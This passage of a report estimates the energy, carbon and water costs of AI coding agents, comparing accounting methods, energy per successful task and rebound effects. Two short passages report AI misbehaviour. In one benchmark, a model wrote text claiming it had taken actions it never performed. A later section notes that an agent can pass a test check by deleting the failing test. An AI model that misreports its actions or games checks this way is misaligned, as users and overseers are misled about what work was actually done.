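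Both figures for training cover only the final runs that produced the released model. Developers also run experiments, test settings and abandon models. Llopis-Garcia cites Epoch AI's estimates that final runs use 10% to 23% of the computing for research and development at three companies. He estimates that all development uses 0.67 to 2.5 times as much energy as serving customers. For the invented session, that adds 125 to 465 g at the US average, in place of the 153 g. He reports development separately because the ratio describes a whole company or the industry, not the model a customer chose.

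Allocation also affects comparisons between models. If a company retires a model early, its training emissions are spread over fewer tokens, so emissions per token rise. Some small models learn from the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. Bistline and colleagues propose counting the electricity used to generate those outputs towards the small model's emissions, but not the electricity used to train the larger model. Accountants treat recycled aluminium similarly, counting the energy for reprocessing it but not for the original smelting.

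### The Software Carbon Intensity formula

The Green Software Foundation's standard expresses the electricity and hardware terms as a rate:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the electricity used, I is its carbon intensity, M is the share of emissions from hardware manufacture, and R is the number of functional units. With Llopis-Garcia's figures for hardware and buildings, the numerator is about 214 g for the invented session, which gives a score of 214 g per session, 2.1 g per model call or 18 g per million tokens.

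The last of these is low only because almost all of the session's tokens are cache reads. A chatbot answer of 500 tokens that uses 0.3 Wh emits about 205 g per million tokens from electricity alone, more than ten times the agent's score, but the agent's session uses as much electricity as 2,000 such answers.

The extension to AI, which the foundation ratified in December 2025, sets separate rules for model users and providers. Users can report per token, but providers must report per arithmetic operation, per training token or per billion parameters, and must count failed runs, tests of different settings and discarded model versions as part of training. Providers' scores would therefore include much of the development work that Meta's training figures leave out.

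### Two methods for company accounts

When a company buys an agent as a service, the agent's emissions fall under Scope 3, the GHG Protocol's category for a company's supply chain. Two methods published in 2026, one by Watershed and one by Llopis-Garcia, aim to estimate these emissions from the records such a company has. Both have a commercial interest, since Watershed sells carbon accounting and Llopis-Garcia is a founder of SOMA AI, whose software applies his method.

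Bistline and colleagues describe three tiers of calculation:

- The Spend Tier multiplies the bill by 0.134 kg per dollar, the average for the data processing and hosting industry.
- The Activity Tier multiplies input tokens by 0.32 Wh per thousand and output tokens by 0.96, then applies PUE, carbon intensity and the hardware share. It lists training separately.
- The Provider Tier uses emissions per million tokens that the provider publishes.

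The recommended tier is the highest one for which a company has data. In one example, FinCo spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. The Spend Tier gives 13.4 tonnes. The Activity Tier gives 5.4 tonnes on a location basis and 3.7 on a market basis, both including 1.8 tonnes for training. The Provider Tier, with Google's figures standing in for those of FinCo's provider, gives 4.5 and 3.2 tonnes. More detailed data seems to lower the estimate.

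For an agent, the order of the two estimates reverses. The invented session costs $5.72, so the Spend Tier gives about 770 g. The Activity Tier gives 4.2 kWh and about 1,640 g, plus 1,190 g for training. Cache reads make up 98% of the session's tokens, and the default rates count them as fresh input. FinCo has no cache reads, and a quarter of its tokens are output. If cache reads count at 10% of the fresh rate, as in Hausfather's calculation, the session's electricity falls from 4.2 to about 0.5 kWh. Bistline and colleagues acknowledge that a single input rate can overstate agents' electricity use, and their method accepts a separate cache rate if a provider ever discloses one.

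Llopis-Garcia points out another flaw in the default rates. Bistline and colleagues derived them from Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, assuming a prompt of about 500 tokens. Google's figure already includes building overheads, so multiplying by PUE counts them twice. The effect is only about 10%, far smaller than the effect of the missing cache rate.

Llopis-Garcia starts from whichever records a company has. The best would be a carbon figure from the supplier for that customer's own use, but no major provider offers one at the level of a service or a model. After that come exact token counts, then numbers of messages or user accounts, which he converts into typical token counts, and finally spending. His formula is:

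emissions = effective tokens × (electricity + hardware + construction) + all billed tokens × training

Each term in the formula is a rate per token that depends on the size of the model, and the electricity rate also depends on the region. He estimates the energy use of closed models rather than measuring it. He sorts them into small, mid-sized and frontier classes, by published size or by the provider's price tier, and gives each class the average energy of open models of that size.

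| Method, at 341 g per kWh | Session without training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llopis-Garcia, mid-sized model | 43 g | 35 g |
| Llopis-Garcia, frontier model | 161 g | 153 g |
| Bistline and colleagues, Spend Tier | 770 g | not listed separately |
| Bistline and colleagues, Activity Tier | 1,640 g | 1,190 g |

When training is included, the highest total for the same session log is 36 times the lowest. Llopis-Garcia's figures are probably too low, especially for mid-sized models. He uses the energy of the most efficient server settings that still stream at least 20 tokens a second to each user. Averaging over all settings that meet this minimum would multiply his mid-sized estimate by 2.8. Published estimates for a chatbot answer are 2.4 to 7.2 times his where the model could be mid-sized. For frontier models, some published estimates are higher than his and some are lower. He has not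 tested the method against metered electricity.

He also compared his physical estimates with spend-based ones. For the same purchase, an inflation-adjusted average emission factor for computer services gives 1.7 times his estimate for GPT-4o mini at the world-average carbon intensity, and 12.3 times for the more expensive GPT-4o in the eastern United States. On the Swedish grid, the ratio rises to between 10.7 and 46.7, because the bill stays the same while the physical emissions fall.

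These ratios don't measure the error in the spend-based figure, because that figure covers the supplier's whole business, including offices and other services, and his own estimate may be low. If the published estimates for mid-sized models are right, the 12.3-fold gap shrinks to between two and five. The stronger objection to using spending is that the figure falls when a provider cuts its prices, even if the servers use as much electricity as before, and stays the same when an agent moves to a cleaner grid.

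Companies' estimated emissions depend far more on agents than on chat. Llopis-Garcia estimates emissions of 8.5 kg a year for an imaginary firm of 200 people who use a chat assistant and a modest amount of direct model access. For fifty developers who use coding agents heavily, the estimate is 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a frontier one. The frontier estimate falls to about 5 tonnes if the developers spend the same amount of money with either model, because the frontier model's higher price means they buy fewer tokens.

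Neither method is an official standard. The GHG Protocol is rewriting its corporate rules, and it expects a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and the final version at the end of 2028.

### Running agents when and where power is cleaner

Someone who leaves an agent working overnight may not care when or in which country it runs. Yan and colleagues built a planner, AgentDecarbonizer, that uses this flexibility to cut emissions. A small model on the user's computer deliberately overestimates how long the job will take. The planner then picks the lowest-carbon 15-minute slots before the deadline across four grids, and revises the plan while the agent works. The cache doesn't move with the job, so the planner switches grids only if the saving exceeds the emissions from processing the context again.

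To test the planner, they recorded the open-source agent OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.4, as it completed 60 tasks, and joined the tasks into six long jobs. They then replayed the records in a simulator with carbon data for February 2026. With a 24-hour deadline, the planner cut emissions by 57.9% compared with the average of the four grids, and by 37.5% compared with starting immediately on whichever grid was cleanest at the time. With a three-hour deadline, the savings were 34.9% and 3.3%.

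These percentages imply that choosing the cleanest grid at the start saves about a third. Waiting and switching grids added almost nothing with three hours to spare but a great deal with 24. The planner used California most often because of its cleanest hours, even though its yearly average carbon intensity was the highest of the four grids.

The savings rest on several assumptions:

- The simulator moved calls freely between regions, but OpenAI does not let users of GPT-5.4 choose a region for each call. Some other services, such as Google Cloud, do offer a choice of location.
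- The cache lasts 24 hours, so an agent can pause without losing it.
- Emissions include only the model's electricity, not hardware or training.
- Cache reads use 10% as much energy as fresh input, a ratio taken from prices.

Their energy rates are also about five times Couch's, which raises the grams but not the percentages.

The cache assumption matters a lot for services with a short cache lifetime. If the invented session pauses for several hours before call 80 and the cache expires, the old history has to be processed again. At Couch's rates, this adds about 60 Wh to the roughly 190 Wh that the remaining 21 calls would have used. The pause lowers emissions only if the grid is at least 25% cleaner afterwards. Energy per token rises whether or not emissions fall, so an agent that waits for cleaner electricity can look less efficient while emitting less.

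The planner also uses average carbon intensity. Moving an agent's work to a sunny hour in California lowers its share of the grid's emissions. Whether total grid emissions fall depends on which power plants respond to the extra demand, and the simulation does not model this.

### Water

Data centres use water directly for cooling, and power stations use it to generate electricity. In Llopis-Garcia's figures, generation accounts for at least 69% of the total in every region for which he has both. The largest uncertainty is hydropower, because water evaporates from reservoirs and researchers disagree on how much of that to charge to the electricity. Applying his rates per kilowatt-hour to the invented session's 0.6 kWh gives:

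| Location | Carbon | Water, reservoirs counted | Water, reservoirs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 23 g | 3.6 litres | 0.8 litres |
| Northern Virginia | 182 g | 1.5 litres | 1.2 litres |
| Oregon | 194 g | 5.7 litres | 0.4 litres |
| Texas | 225 g | 0.9 litres | 0.8 litres |

Moving the session from Texas to Sweden cuts its carbon emissions by 90%. Its water use stays about the same if reservoirs are left out, but quadruples if they are included. Including reservoirs also moves Oregon from the lowest water use of the four regions to the highest. The figures are rough, partly because the data on how each region generates its electricity date from 2018.

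A litre of cooling water also matters more in a dry place than in a wet one. When Llopis-Garcia weights cooling water by local scarcity, Texas has the highest figure of the 15 places he rates, more than 100 times Sweden's. Balani warns that moving agents to a region with plenty of renewable power can lower emissions but worsen water stress if the region is prone to drought. Alternatives to evaporative cooling use less water but more electricity, so they don't remove the conflict.

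## Dividing the cost by the tasks that succeed

The estimates so far put the hypothetical session of 100 calls at about 600 Wh, whether or not it fixes the bug. The energy used per fixed bug therefore includes the sessions that fail. If a model solves 70% of its tasks, 100 sessions use 60 kWh and fix 70 bugs, which is about 860 Wh per fix.

Suppose the engineer switches to a smaller model that uses half the energy per token and processes the same number of tokens, but solves only 30% of its tasks.

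| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per million tokens | 50 Wh | 25 Wh |
| Energy per session | 600 Wh | 300 Wh |
| Sessions that succeed | 70% | 30% |
| Energy per successful task | 857 Wh | 1,000 Wh |

The smaller model uses half as much energy per token, per call and per session, but 17% more per fix because it solves fewer tasks. To use less energy per fix than the larger model, it would need to solve more than 35% of its tasks, which is half the larger model's success rate.

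### Submitted, completed and successful tasks

Panigrahy and colleagues define three measures with the same numerator, the energy of every attempt at every task, including the attempts that fail:

- Energy per submitted task divides it by all the tasks given to the system.
- Energy per completed task divides it by the tasks for which the system returned an answer.
- Energy per successful task divides it by the tasks whose answer passed a check. The paper calls this energy per successful goal (EpSG).

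Energy per successful task therefore equals energy per submitted task divided by the success rate. The study of quantized agents cited earlier calls tasks that passed a check "completed", while Panigrahy and colleagues call them "successful".

A benchmark of 30 conversations shows why the distinction matters. In each one, a model has to call several tools in the right order. The energy figures below are in joules, measured on NVIDIA's GB10.

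| Model | Success rate | Per submitted task | Per completed task | Per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 86% | 983 | 1,029 | 1,145 |
| Granite 8B | 0% | 1,860 | 1,860 | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 2,223 | 2,322 | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 76% | 3,458 | 3,458 | 4,546 |

Granite solved no tasks, although it is second best on the first two measures and returned an answer every time. The researchers read six of its runs and found that it had either written its tool calls as ordinary text or output text saying it had taken an action when it hadn't called the tool.

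For a system with no successes, they suggest calculating a lower bound on the energy per success by dividing the energy per submitted task by the highest success rate that the data plausibly allow. Granite had no successes in 60 runs, which puts that rate at about 6%, so it would need at least 31,000 joules per success, 11 times as much as gpt-oss. The 6% figure assumes that the 60 runs are independent, although they repeat the same 30 conversations.

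Failures are even harder to see in energy per call. In one of their logic tasks, an agent failed twice and succeeded on its third attempt, using 487 joules over 21 calls. That is 23 joules per call, which would be much the same if the agent had succeeded on its first attempt. Counting only the successful attempt gives 159 joules, about a third of the total.

### The break-even rule

An agent usually uses more energy than a single model call, but it may succeed more often. Panigrahy and colleagues compare the two with an index:

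index = agent's energy per successful task ÷ single call's energy per successful task

Above 1, the single call is cheaper per success, and below 1 the agent is. Replacing each energy per successful task with energy per submitted task divided by success rate gives:

index = energy ratio × (single call's success rate ÷ agent's success rate)

The energy ratio is the agent's energy per submitted task divided by the single call's. The index is below 1 only if:

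agent's success rate > energy ratio × single call's success rate

No success rate can exceed 100%, so the agent cannot use less energy per solved task if the single call solves at least 1 ÷ energy ratio of the tasks. For an agent that uses ten times the energy per attempt, that threshold is 10%. If the single call solves 5%, the agent has to solve more than half of the tasks to use less energy per solved task.

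The same rule applies when comparing two models. The larger model in the opening example uses twice the energy, so it has to succeed more than twice as often to use less energy per successful task. It narrowly does, succeeding 70% of the time compared with 30% for the smaller model.

At Couch's rates, a single call that reads 100,000 tokens of project files and writes a short patch uses about 40 Wh, a fifteenth of the 600 Wh used in the invented agent session. If the agent solves 70% of its tasks, it uses less energy per fix than the single call only when the single call solves fewer than about 5%. This comparison favors the single call, though, because it leaves out the work someone has to do to pick the right files and run the tests afterwards.

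### Agents against single calls

The experiments cover 11,621 tasks and eight models, with one billion to 70 billion parameters, on an Intel machine, a GB10, a Mac and one remote service. For 5,561 of these tasks, Panigrahy and colleagues compared a single call that answered the prompt without tools with an agent that received the same prompt and instructions to plan and answer thoroughly. In some runs, the agent could also use a calculator or execute code.

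The agent and the single call both succeeded at least ten times in 41 comparisons, covering 22 types of task. In all 41, the agent used between 1.84 and 51.21 times as much energy per success as the single call. The ratio was smallest on a hard reasoning question and largest on a geography question, where the agent used 840 joules and the single call used 16. Both answered these two questions correctly every time.

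On one problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the single call wrote 130 tokens and used 142 joules. The agent made a plan, solved the problem twice and then wrote a final answer, using 778 tokens and 853 joules in total. The extra energy went into writing more tokens, as energy per output token was almost the same, at 1.09 joules for the single call and 1.10 for the agent. The two were equally efficient by that measure, but the agent used six times the energy to reach the same correct answer.

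In 40 of the 41 comparisons, the agent would have used more energy per solved task than a single call even if it had solved every task. The exception was a factual question for TinyLlama, a model with one billion parameters. The single call got it right only 14% of the time and the agent used about five times the energy, so the agent had to be right 71% of the time to match the single call, but it was right 19% of the time.

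Access to tools did not change the result. On 50 GSM8K problems, an agent running Qwen3 30B used a tool on every problem and solved 45, while a single call solved 48. Mistral 7B solved 10 as an agent and 21 in a single call. As an agent, Mistral often passed the calculator a phrase such as the cost per night instead of a number.

A task that required one exact calculation reversed the outcome. With Mistral 7B, the single call worked through the arithmetic in text, used 1,188 joules per run and was right in 3 of 30 runs. The agent used a calculator, which took 400 joules per run, and was right in 27 of 30. The agent therefore used 444 joules per success, against 11,879 for the single call, an index of 0.04. With the other three models, the single call never got the answer, and the upper bound on the index was 0.17 or lower. With Qwen3 30B, the agent used less energy per success even though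 it used 43% more per run than the single call, because it solved the task in all 30 runs.

Requiring at least ten successes could have excluded cases in which the agent cost less, since agents do best where single calls rarely succeed. Panigrahy and colleagues tested this by lowering the minimum to one success. That added nine comparisons, and the agent cost more in all of them, though in one the index was only 1.02.

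### Choosing a model

Panigrahy and colleagues also compared models. They ranked TinyLlama 1B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B on seven types of task, separately for single calls and for agents, which gave 14 rankings, two of them without TinyLlama. In six of the 14, the winner changed when the models were ranked by energy per successful task instead of energy per submitted task.

All six changes were from TinyLlama to Qwen3. As an agent on the arithmetic question, TinyLlama used 622 joules per run, 14% less than Qwen3's 724. But TinyLlama was right in 6 of 60 runs and Qwen3 in all 30, so TinyLlama used 6,224 joules per correct answer and Qwen3 used 724. Five of the six changes held in a test that assumed the best plausible luck for TinyLlama and the worst for Qwen3.

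The larger model did not always use more energy to run. Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it used the least energy on both measures in several rankings. In all 14 rankings, the model that used the least energy per success also took the least time per success.

### What a failed attempt costs

To measure the resources that retries use, Panigrahy and colleagues ran a Mistral 7B agent on nine types of task, with ten tasks of each type, and forced zero, one or two timeouts per task. After each timeout, the agent started the task again from the beginning.

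On reasoning tasks, each failed attempt added 0.91 to 1.08 times the energy of a task that succeeded on the first attempt. On the arithmetic task, two forced failures raised the energy per task from 2,072 to 5,468 joules. But energy per call fell from 414 to 391 joules, so a report of that figure alone would show a small improvement.

Tasks where the agent made only one model call per attempt were affected more, because the failed call kept using energy until it timed out. Two forced failures multiplied the energy these tasks used by 3.5 to 8.7.

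A simple way to budget, then, is to multiply the energy of one attempt by the number of attempts allowed. This doesn't show whether a retry is worth making, which depends on how often retries succeed. The experiment did not measure that, because the researchers chose when the failures happened.

### How far this applies to frontier agents

The largest model whose energy the study fully measured has 30 billion parameters, because the one with 70 billion ran on a remote service. The factor of 51 is therefore not a measurement of Claude Code or Codex.

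The tasks are also much simpler than a software repair. Of the 41 comparisons, 37 repeat a single question, so their narrow error margins reflect variation between runs of the same question, not differences between questions. The other four each use 50 different questions and gave factors of 4.8, 15.6, 27.1 and 41.1.

The agent was basic. It restarted after an error but never checked whether its answer was right, whereas a coding agent typically runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. The index also excludes any task that requires an action in the outside world, because a single call cannot take one. Most of what people pay coding agents for requires such actions.

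The break-even rule holds for any model, but its result changes as models improve. Better models answer more of the simple questions in one call, which makes an agent harder to justify for them. They also complete long tasks that no single call could attempt, and for those tasks the useful comparison is between one agent and another.

Astekin and colleagues reached a similar result on five software tasks, including writing short functions, detecting security flaws and reading system logs. They compared a single query with one agent, two agents and a team of four, and looked for set-ups that no other set-up beat on accuracy, energy and speed together. Of the 66 they found, 36 were single queries, 23 used one agent and only one used the team. The single query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks. The team had the highest on detecting security flaws, where its members argued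 over the code in a mock trial. These models were small too, with at most 20 billion parameters.

### Agents that repair real software

Studies of coding agents on SWE-bench problems come closer to the invented session, but most report energy per run, so calculating the energy per solved problem also requires the success rates.

In *SWEnergy*, Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan (2025) ran four agent programs on 50 such problems, three times each, with two very small models. OpenHands used the least energy, about 23 kJ (6.4 Wh) a run, but fixed none of the problems. AutoCodeRover used 208 kJ (58 Wh) a run with Qwen-3 1.7B and fixed an average of two problems in 50. At that 4% success rate, each fix took about 1,450 Wh, more than the invented session's 860 Wh, even though the model is small enough to run on a modest workstation.

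Ranking agents by energy per run would put OpenHands first, even though it fixed nothing in 150 runs. That ranking is wrong for anyone who wants a fix, but the data are not enough to show that OpenHands uses more energy per fix than the others. Its true success rate could be as high as 2.4%, which would mean about 270 Wh per fix. When success rates are near zero, energy per fix is almost useless as a measure, and the only remedy is a larger test or an easier set of problems.

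*Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with two systems that split the work among several agents, all running the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| System | Tokens per run | Output tokens per run | GPU energy per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.81 million | 16,800 | 10.3 kJ |
| BOAD, several agents | 3.93 million | 28,500 | 17.5 kJ |
| HyperAgent, several agents | 2.47 million | 48,500 | 25.6 kJ |

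HyperAgent used the most energy even though it processed the fewest tokens, because it wrote almost three times as much text as the single agent. Its agents kept reopening files that others had already read and describing them again. By the break-even rule, HyperAgent can use less energy per fix than the single agent only if the single agent solves fewer than 40% of the problems. BOAD can do so only if the single agent solves fewer than 59%.

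Cho and colleagues then gave both team systems a shared search agent that keeps a record of what it has read and returns file locations instead of copied text. GPU energy per run fell by 11% to 30%. The share of problems solved stayed the same or rose, so energy per solved problem fell by at least the same percentage.

Another approach is to stop runs early when they are likely to fail. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on a laptop with a 30-billion-parameter model that solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the energy used per fix includes the energy of more than four failed runs. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict failure from signs the model already produces, such as low confidence in its own tokens, long replies and repeated actions.

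Stopping runs that looked likely to fail cut the energy wasted on failures by 15% to 20%, but also lost up to 5% of the successes. If failed and successful runs use about the same energy, and the full 5% is lost, energy per fix falls by roughly 9% to 13%. This is less than 15% to 20% because successful runs still need their full energy and there are slightly fewer of them.

### The same calculation in money

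*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already applied this division to prices. It defines the cost of pass as the average cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds, which is $8.17 for the invented session at $5.72 and 70%. The paper compares this with the cost of hiring a human expert. A model that always fails has an infinite cost of pass, so hiring the expert is cheaper.

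The results cover models from 2024 and early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a lower price per token can mean a higher cost per solved problem. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much per correct answer as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. For problems from a difficult mathematics competition, GPT-4o mini came to $14.67 a problem and the reasoning model o3-mini to $2.03, including the cost of using the expert when the model failed, even though GPT-4o mini had the lower price per token.

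Cost of pass assumes that attempts are independent and that someone repeats them until one works. Agents often break both assumptions. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 bugs every time and the other 30 never. One session per bug uses 857 Wh per fix, and further sessions on the other 30 fix nothing. If instead every session has a 70% chance of fixing any bug, repeated sessions fix all 100 at the same 857 Wh each. The average success rate is 70% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs of the same tasks. Panigrahy and colleagues add that an agent usually can't tell that its answer is wrong, so it stops instead of trying again.

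OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposes adding employee time, human review, retries and rework to the cost of running the model, then dividing the total by the number of tasks that met the required standard. OpenAI has an interest in this measure because it favours expensive models that need fewer attempts. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to companies sending more of their work to cheaper models.

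The arithmetic still holds. Suppose an engineer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each session, and the smaller model from the opening example also costs half as much to run.

| | Larger model, 70% | Smaller model, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per success | $8.17 | $9.53 |
| Model and review cost per success | $22 | $43 |

Counting the engineer's review time turns a 17% gap into a near doubling, because the engineer has to check the failures as well. Ten minutes of review on a laptop drawing 30 watts uses only 5 Wh, so energy per successful task barely reflects that time, which is the most expensive part of many failures.

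### Dividing energy by economic value

Counting successes treats a corrected typo and a new payment system as equal. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, weight each success by what the work is worth. They used GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, for which human experts had produced reference work and recorded their time. An AI model judged each output against the expert's. If the output won or tied, it earned the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation, and if it lost it earned nothing. Then:

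net value per joule = (value earned − cost of running the AI) ÷ energy of all runs

| Model | Net value per task | Energy per task | Net value per megajoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $72 | 119 Wh | $168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41 | 27 Wh | $418 |

Gemma produces 2.5 times as much value per unit of energy as GLM, but it is not the better choice for most users. GLM uses 93 Wh more per task, which emits about 32 g of CO2 at the US average carbon intensity, and brings in about $32 more after hardware costs. Value per joule is the right guide when electricity is the scarce resource, as in a data centre that has reached the limit of its power connection and has more work waiting. Someone with a fixed list of tasks would usually do better with GLM.

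The study also shows that cost and time can be poor guides to energy use. GPT-OSS 120B cost about as much as GLM 5.2 and took about as long, but used 68% less energy. Running one model on eight chips instead of a single chip used 3.2 times the energy to finish 22% sooner, with almost no change in the value produced.

In net value per joule, the value is much less certain than the energy. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM with experts who had used AI themselves, its net value per joule fell by 70%. Those experts worked faster, which made each task worth less, and GLM matched their work only about half as often. The AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. The cost also leaves out human review of the output. GDPval has had this problem from the start. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) noted that its early speed and cost figures covered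 only the model's running time and price, not the human work needed in practice.

### What counts as a success

Every measure in this section depends on a check that can separate good work from bad. Such checks exist for arithmetic and for code with tests. For a summary or a plan, Panigrahy and colleagues could check only length, language and required terms, so a fluent but false summary would pass. Where no check exists, they report energy per completed task and leave energy per successful task blank.

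Even simple checks misjudge some answers. The researchers judged 31 outputs by hand and agreed with their automatic check on 28. The other three were correct, but the check had rejected them because the model repeated a number from the question at the end. Under looser rules, up to 146 failures counted as successes, mostly for the single calls, but the agent still cost more in every comparison. A check that errs more often for one system than another can skew the ranking without anyone noticing.

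Pass-or-fail scoring also discards information. A patch that needs one more line counts the same as a patch that deletes the wrong file. As a practical compromise, OpenAI's scorecard sorts results into those that are ready to use, need correction or have to be finished by a person. If the invented agent's 100 sessions split 50, 20 and 30, the energy is 1,200 Wh per ready result, or 857 Wh per result that was either ready or usable after correction. Publishing all three counts lets readers decide which figure fits their case.

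Some failures appear only later. Suppose ten of the 70 fixes turn out to break something else, and the engineer runs ten more sessions to repair them, seven of which work. The total is then 66 kWh for 67 lasting fixes, or about 985 Wh each, 15% more than the figure when the tests passed. A benchmark doesn't include this extra energy because it ends when the tests finish.

Rewarding a team or training a model for passing the check also encourages passing it without completing the task. For example, an agent can satisfy a check that only reruns the project's tests by deleting a failing test. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that SWE-bench guards against this by hiding its tests from the agent. A company's own tests, however, are usually in the same folder as the code.

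People can also improve the figure without improving the agent. Panigrahy and colleagues list three ways: choosing easier tasks, stopping tasks early and measuring less of the hardware. They recommend publishing the task set, the completion and success rates and the measurement boundary alongside the result. Stopping early is the hardest to judge because it can also be good practice, as in *AgentStop*. A team that abandons every difficult bug after five calls will report low energy per fix but leave those bugs for someone else to repair.

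## Adding up total use, and whether efficiency lowers it

Energy per successful task helps someone choose between agents, but power stations have to supply the total, which is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. So the total can rise even as every agent becomes more efficient.

### From one session to a power station

Bahi's TokWatt database includes a simple rule for scaling up personal use. If N people each use E watt-hours a day, their average power is:

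average power = N × E ÷ 24 hours

If a billion people each use E watt-hours (Wh) a day, their average power draw is E ÷ 24 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so every 24 Wh of daily use per person requires about one more reactor. Over a year, they use 0.365 × E terawatt-hours (TWh), where one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

If 100 million people each ran the invented 100-call session once a day, at 600 Wh a session, they would use 60 million kWh a day. That is an average draw of 2.5 GW, or 22 TWh a year, about 4% of the 565 TWh that the research firm Gartner expects all the world's data centres to use in 2026. Given the uncertainty about cache reads, a session could use between 190 and 1,280 Wh, which would put the average draw between 0.8 and 5.3 GW. If everyone ran their session in the same eight hours, data centres would need 7.5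 GW during those hours, again assuming 600 Wh a session.

Bahi applies the rule to several patterns of daily use:

| Daily use per person | Energy per person | Average power for a billion people | Compared with all data centres in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chat answers and 3 reasoning answers | 21 Wh | 0.88 GW | 1.4% |
| The same, plus a long document, two images and one agent task | 176 Wh | 7.3 GW | 11% |
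| 20 chat answers and 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 63 GW | 97% |

The single agent task accounts for 85% of the 176 Wh. Chat alone is a small load. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, which at 0.34 Wh each would draw about 14 megawatts (MW), or 1.4% of one reactor's output.

Bahi presents these patterns as illustrations, not forecasts. His figure of 150 Wh per agent task comes from Hausfather's records of his own work. Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh would put the last row between 25 and 122 GW.

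### What a median leaves out

Total use depends on the average use per person, which a few heavy users can raise far above the median. Bain, a consultancy, reports that the top 5% of users in a company often consume more tokens than the other 95% combined.

Suppose that, out of 100 million people, 95 million ask a chatbot 20 questions a day at 0.3 Wh each, and the other 5 million run the invented session once a day. The median person uses 6 Wh a day, but the mean is about 36 Wh. The total draw is therefore 149 MW, six times the 25 MW found by multiplying the median by 100 million. The 5 million heavy users account for 84% of the electricity. If each of them ran ten sessions a day, the median would still be 6 Wh.

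The same problem affects Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt. If one prompt in every hundred became an agent task of 150 Wh, the median would stay at about 0.24 Wh while the average rose to 1.74 Wh, about seven times the median.

### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people may use more of it, and the extra use cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Let g be the factor by which the energy per task falls, and h the factor by which the number of tasks grows. Then:

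new total ÷ old total = h ÷ g

Total energy falls only if h is smaller than g, meaning that use grows by less than efficiency improves. If use stayed the same, the saving would be 1 − 1/g of the old total. The extra use takes back (h − 1)/g of the old total, so the share of the expected saving that people lose is:

rebound = (h − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

In the table, the 100 million daily sessions start at 2.5 GW, and then the energy per session halves.

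| Growth in the number of sessions | New draw | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 GW | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 GW | 50% |
| 2 times | 2.5 GW | 100% |
| 2.5 times | 3.1 GW | 150% |

If the rebound is between 0% and 100%, total use still falls, but by less than expected. If it is above 100%, efficiency raises total use. This is called a Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines began to need less of it for each job.

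Agents' total use also grows when sessions get longer, so for them it is safer to define g as the fall in energy per token and h as the growth in total tokens.

### How prices affect the rebound

The size of the rebound depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls by a factor f and the elasticity, written ε, stays constant, then:

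h = f^ε

Suppose that halving the energy per task also halves the task's price. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, use rises by 41% and total energy falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, use doubles and total energy stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its original level and total energy grows by 41%. When the price falls as fast as the energy per task, greater efficiency therefore raises total energy use (a Jevons paradox) only if the elasticity is above 1.

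Prices rarely follow electricity use that closely, because electricity is only part of a provider's costs. If electricity makes up 10% of the costs, halving its use lowers the price by about 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use then rises by only 8%, and total energy still falls by 46%.

Better cooling saves electricity and little else. A smaller model or a better algorithm also frees up chips, so it can lower the price almost as much as it lowers energy use. Better models accounted for most of Google's efficiency gain on its median prompt, and gains of this kind are the most likely to lower prices and raise use.

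Prices matter less when chips or power are scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. If customers are waiting, a provider that halves its energy per token will probably serve twice as many tokens with the same electricity, a rebound of 100%. Similarly, an engineer who shortens a session frees capacity for someone else, and the data centre's power draw barely changes. The saving may still affect how many more data centres companies decide to build later.

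### The argument that efficiency will not lower the total

In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink as hardware, software and data centres improved. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, say this prediction ignores how people respond to efficiency. They note that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation of chips does more work per unit of electricity. The average PUE of data centres has also fallen steadily while their total electricity use has risen.

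Their example of an efficient model is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Its developers trained it with relatively little energy, but it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so each answer takes more computation than one from an earlier model. Comparing only training energy would therefore make DeepSeek-R1 look better even if it used more electricity overall.

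Luccioni and colleagues distinguish several kinds of rebound:

- A direct rebound occurs when a cheaper service attracts more use of the same service.
- An indirect rebound occurs when people spend the money they saved on something else that uses energy.
- An economy-wide rebound occurs when a technology changes what other industries produce.
- A time rebound occurs when people fill the hours they saved with other activities.

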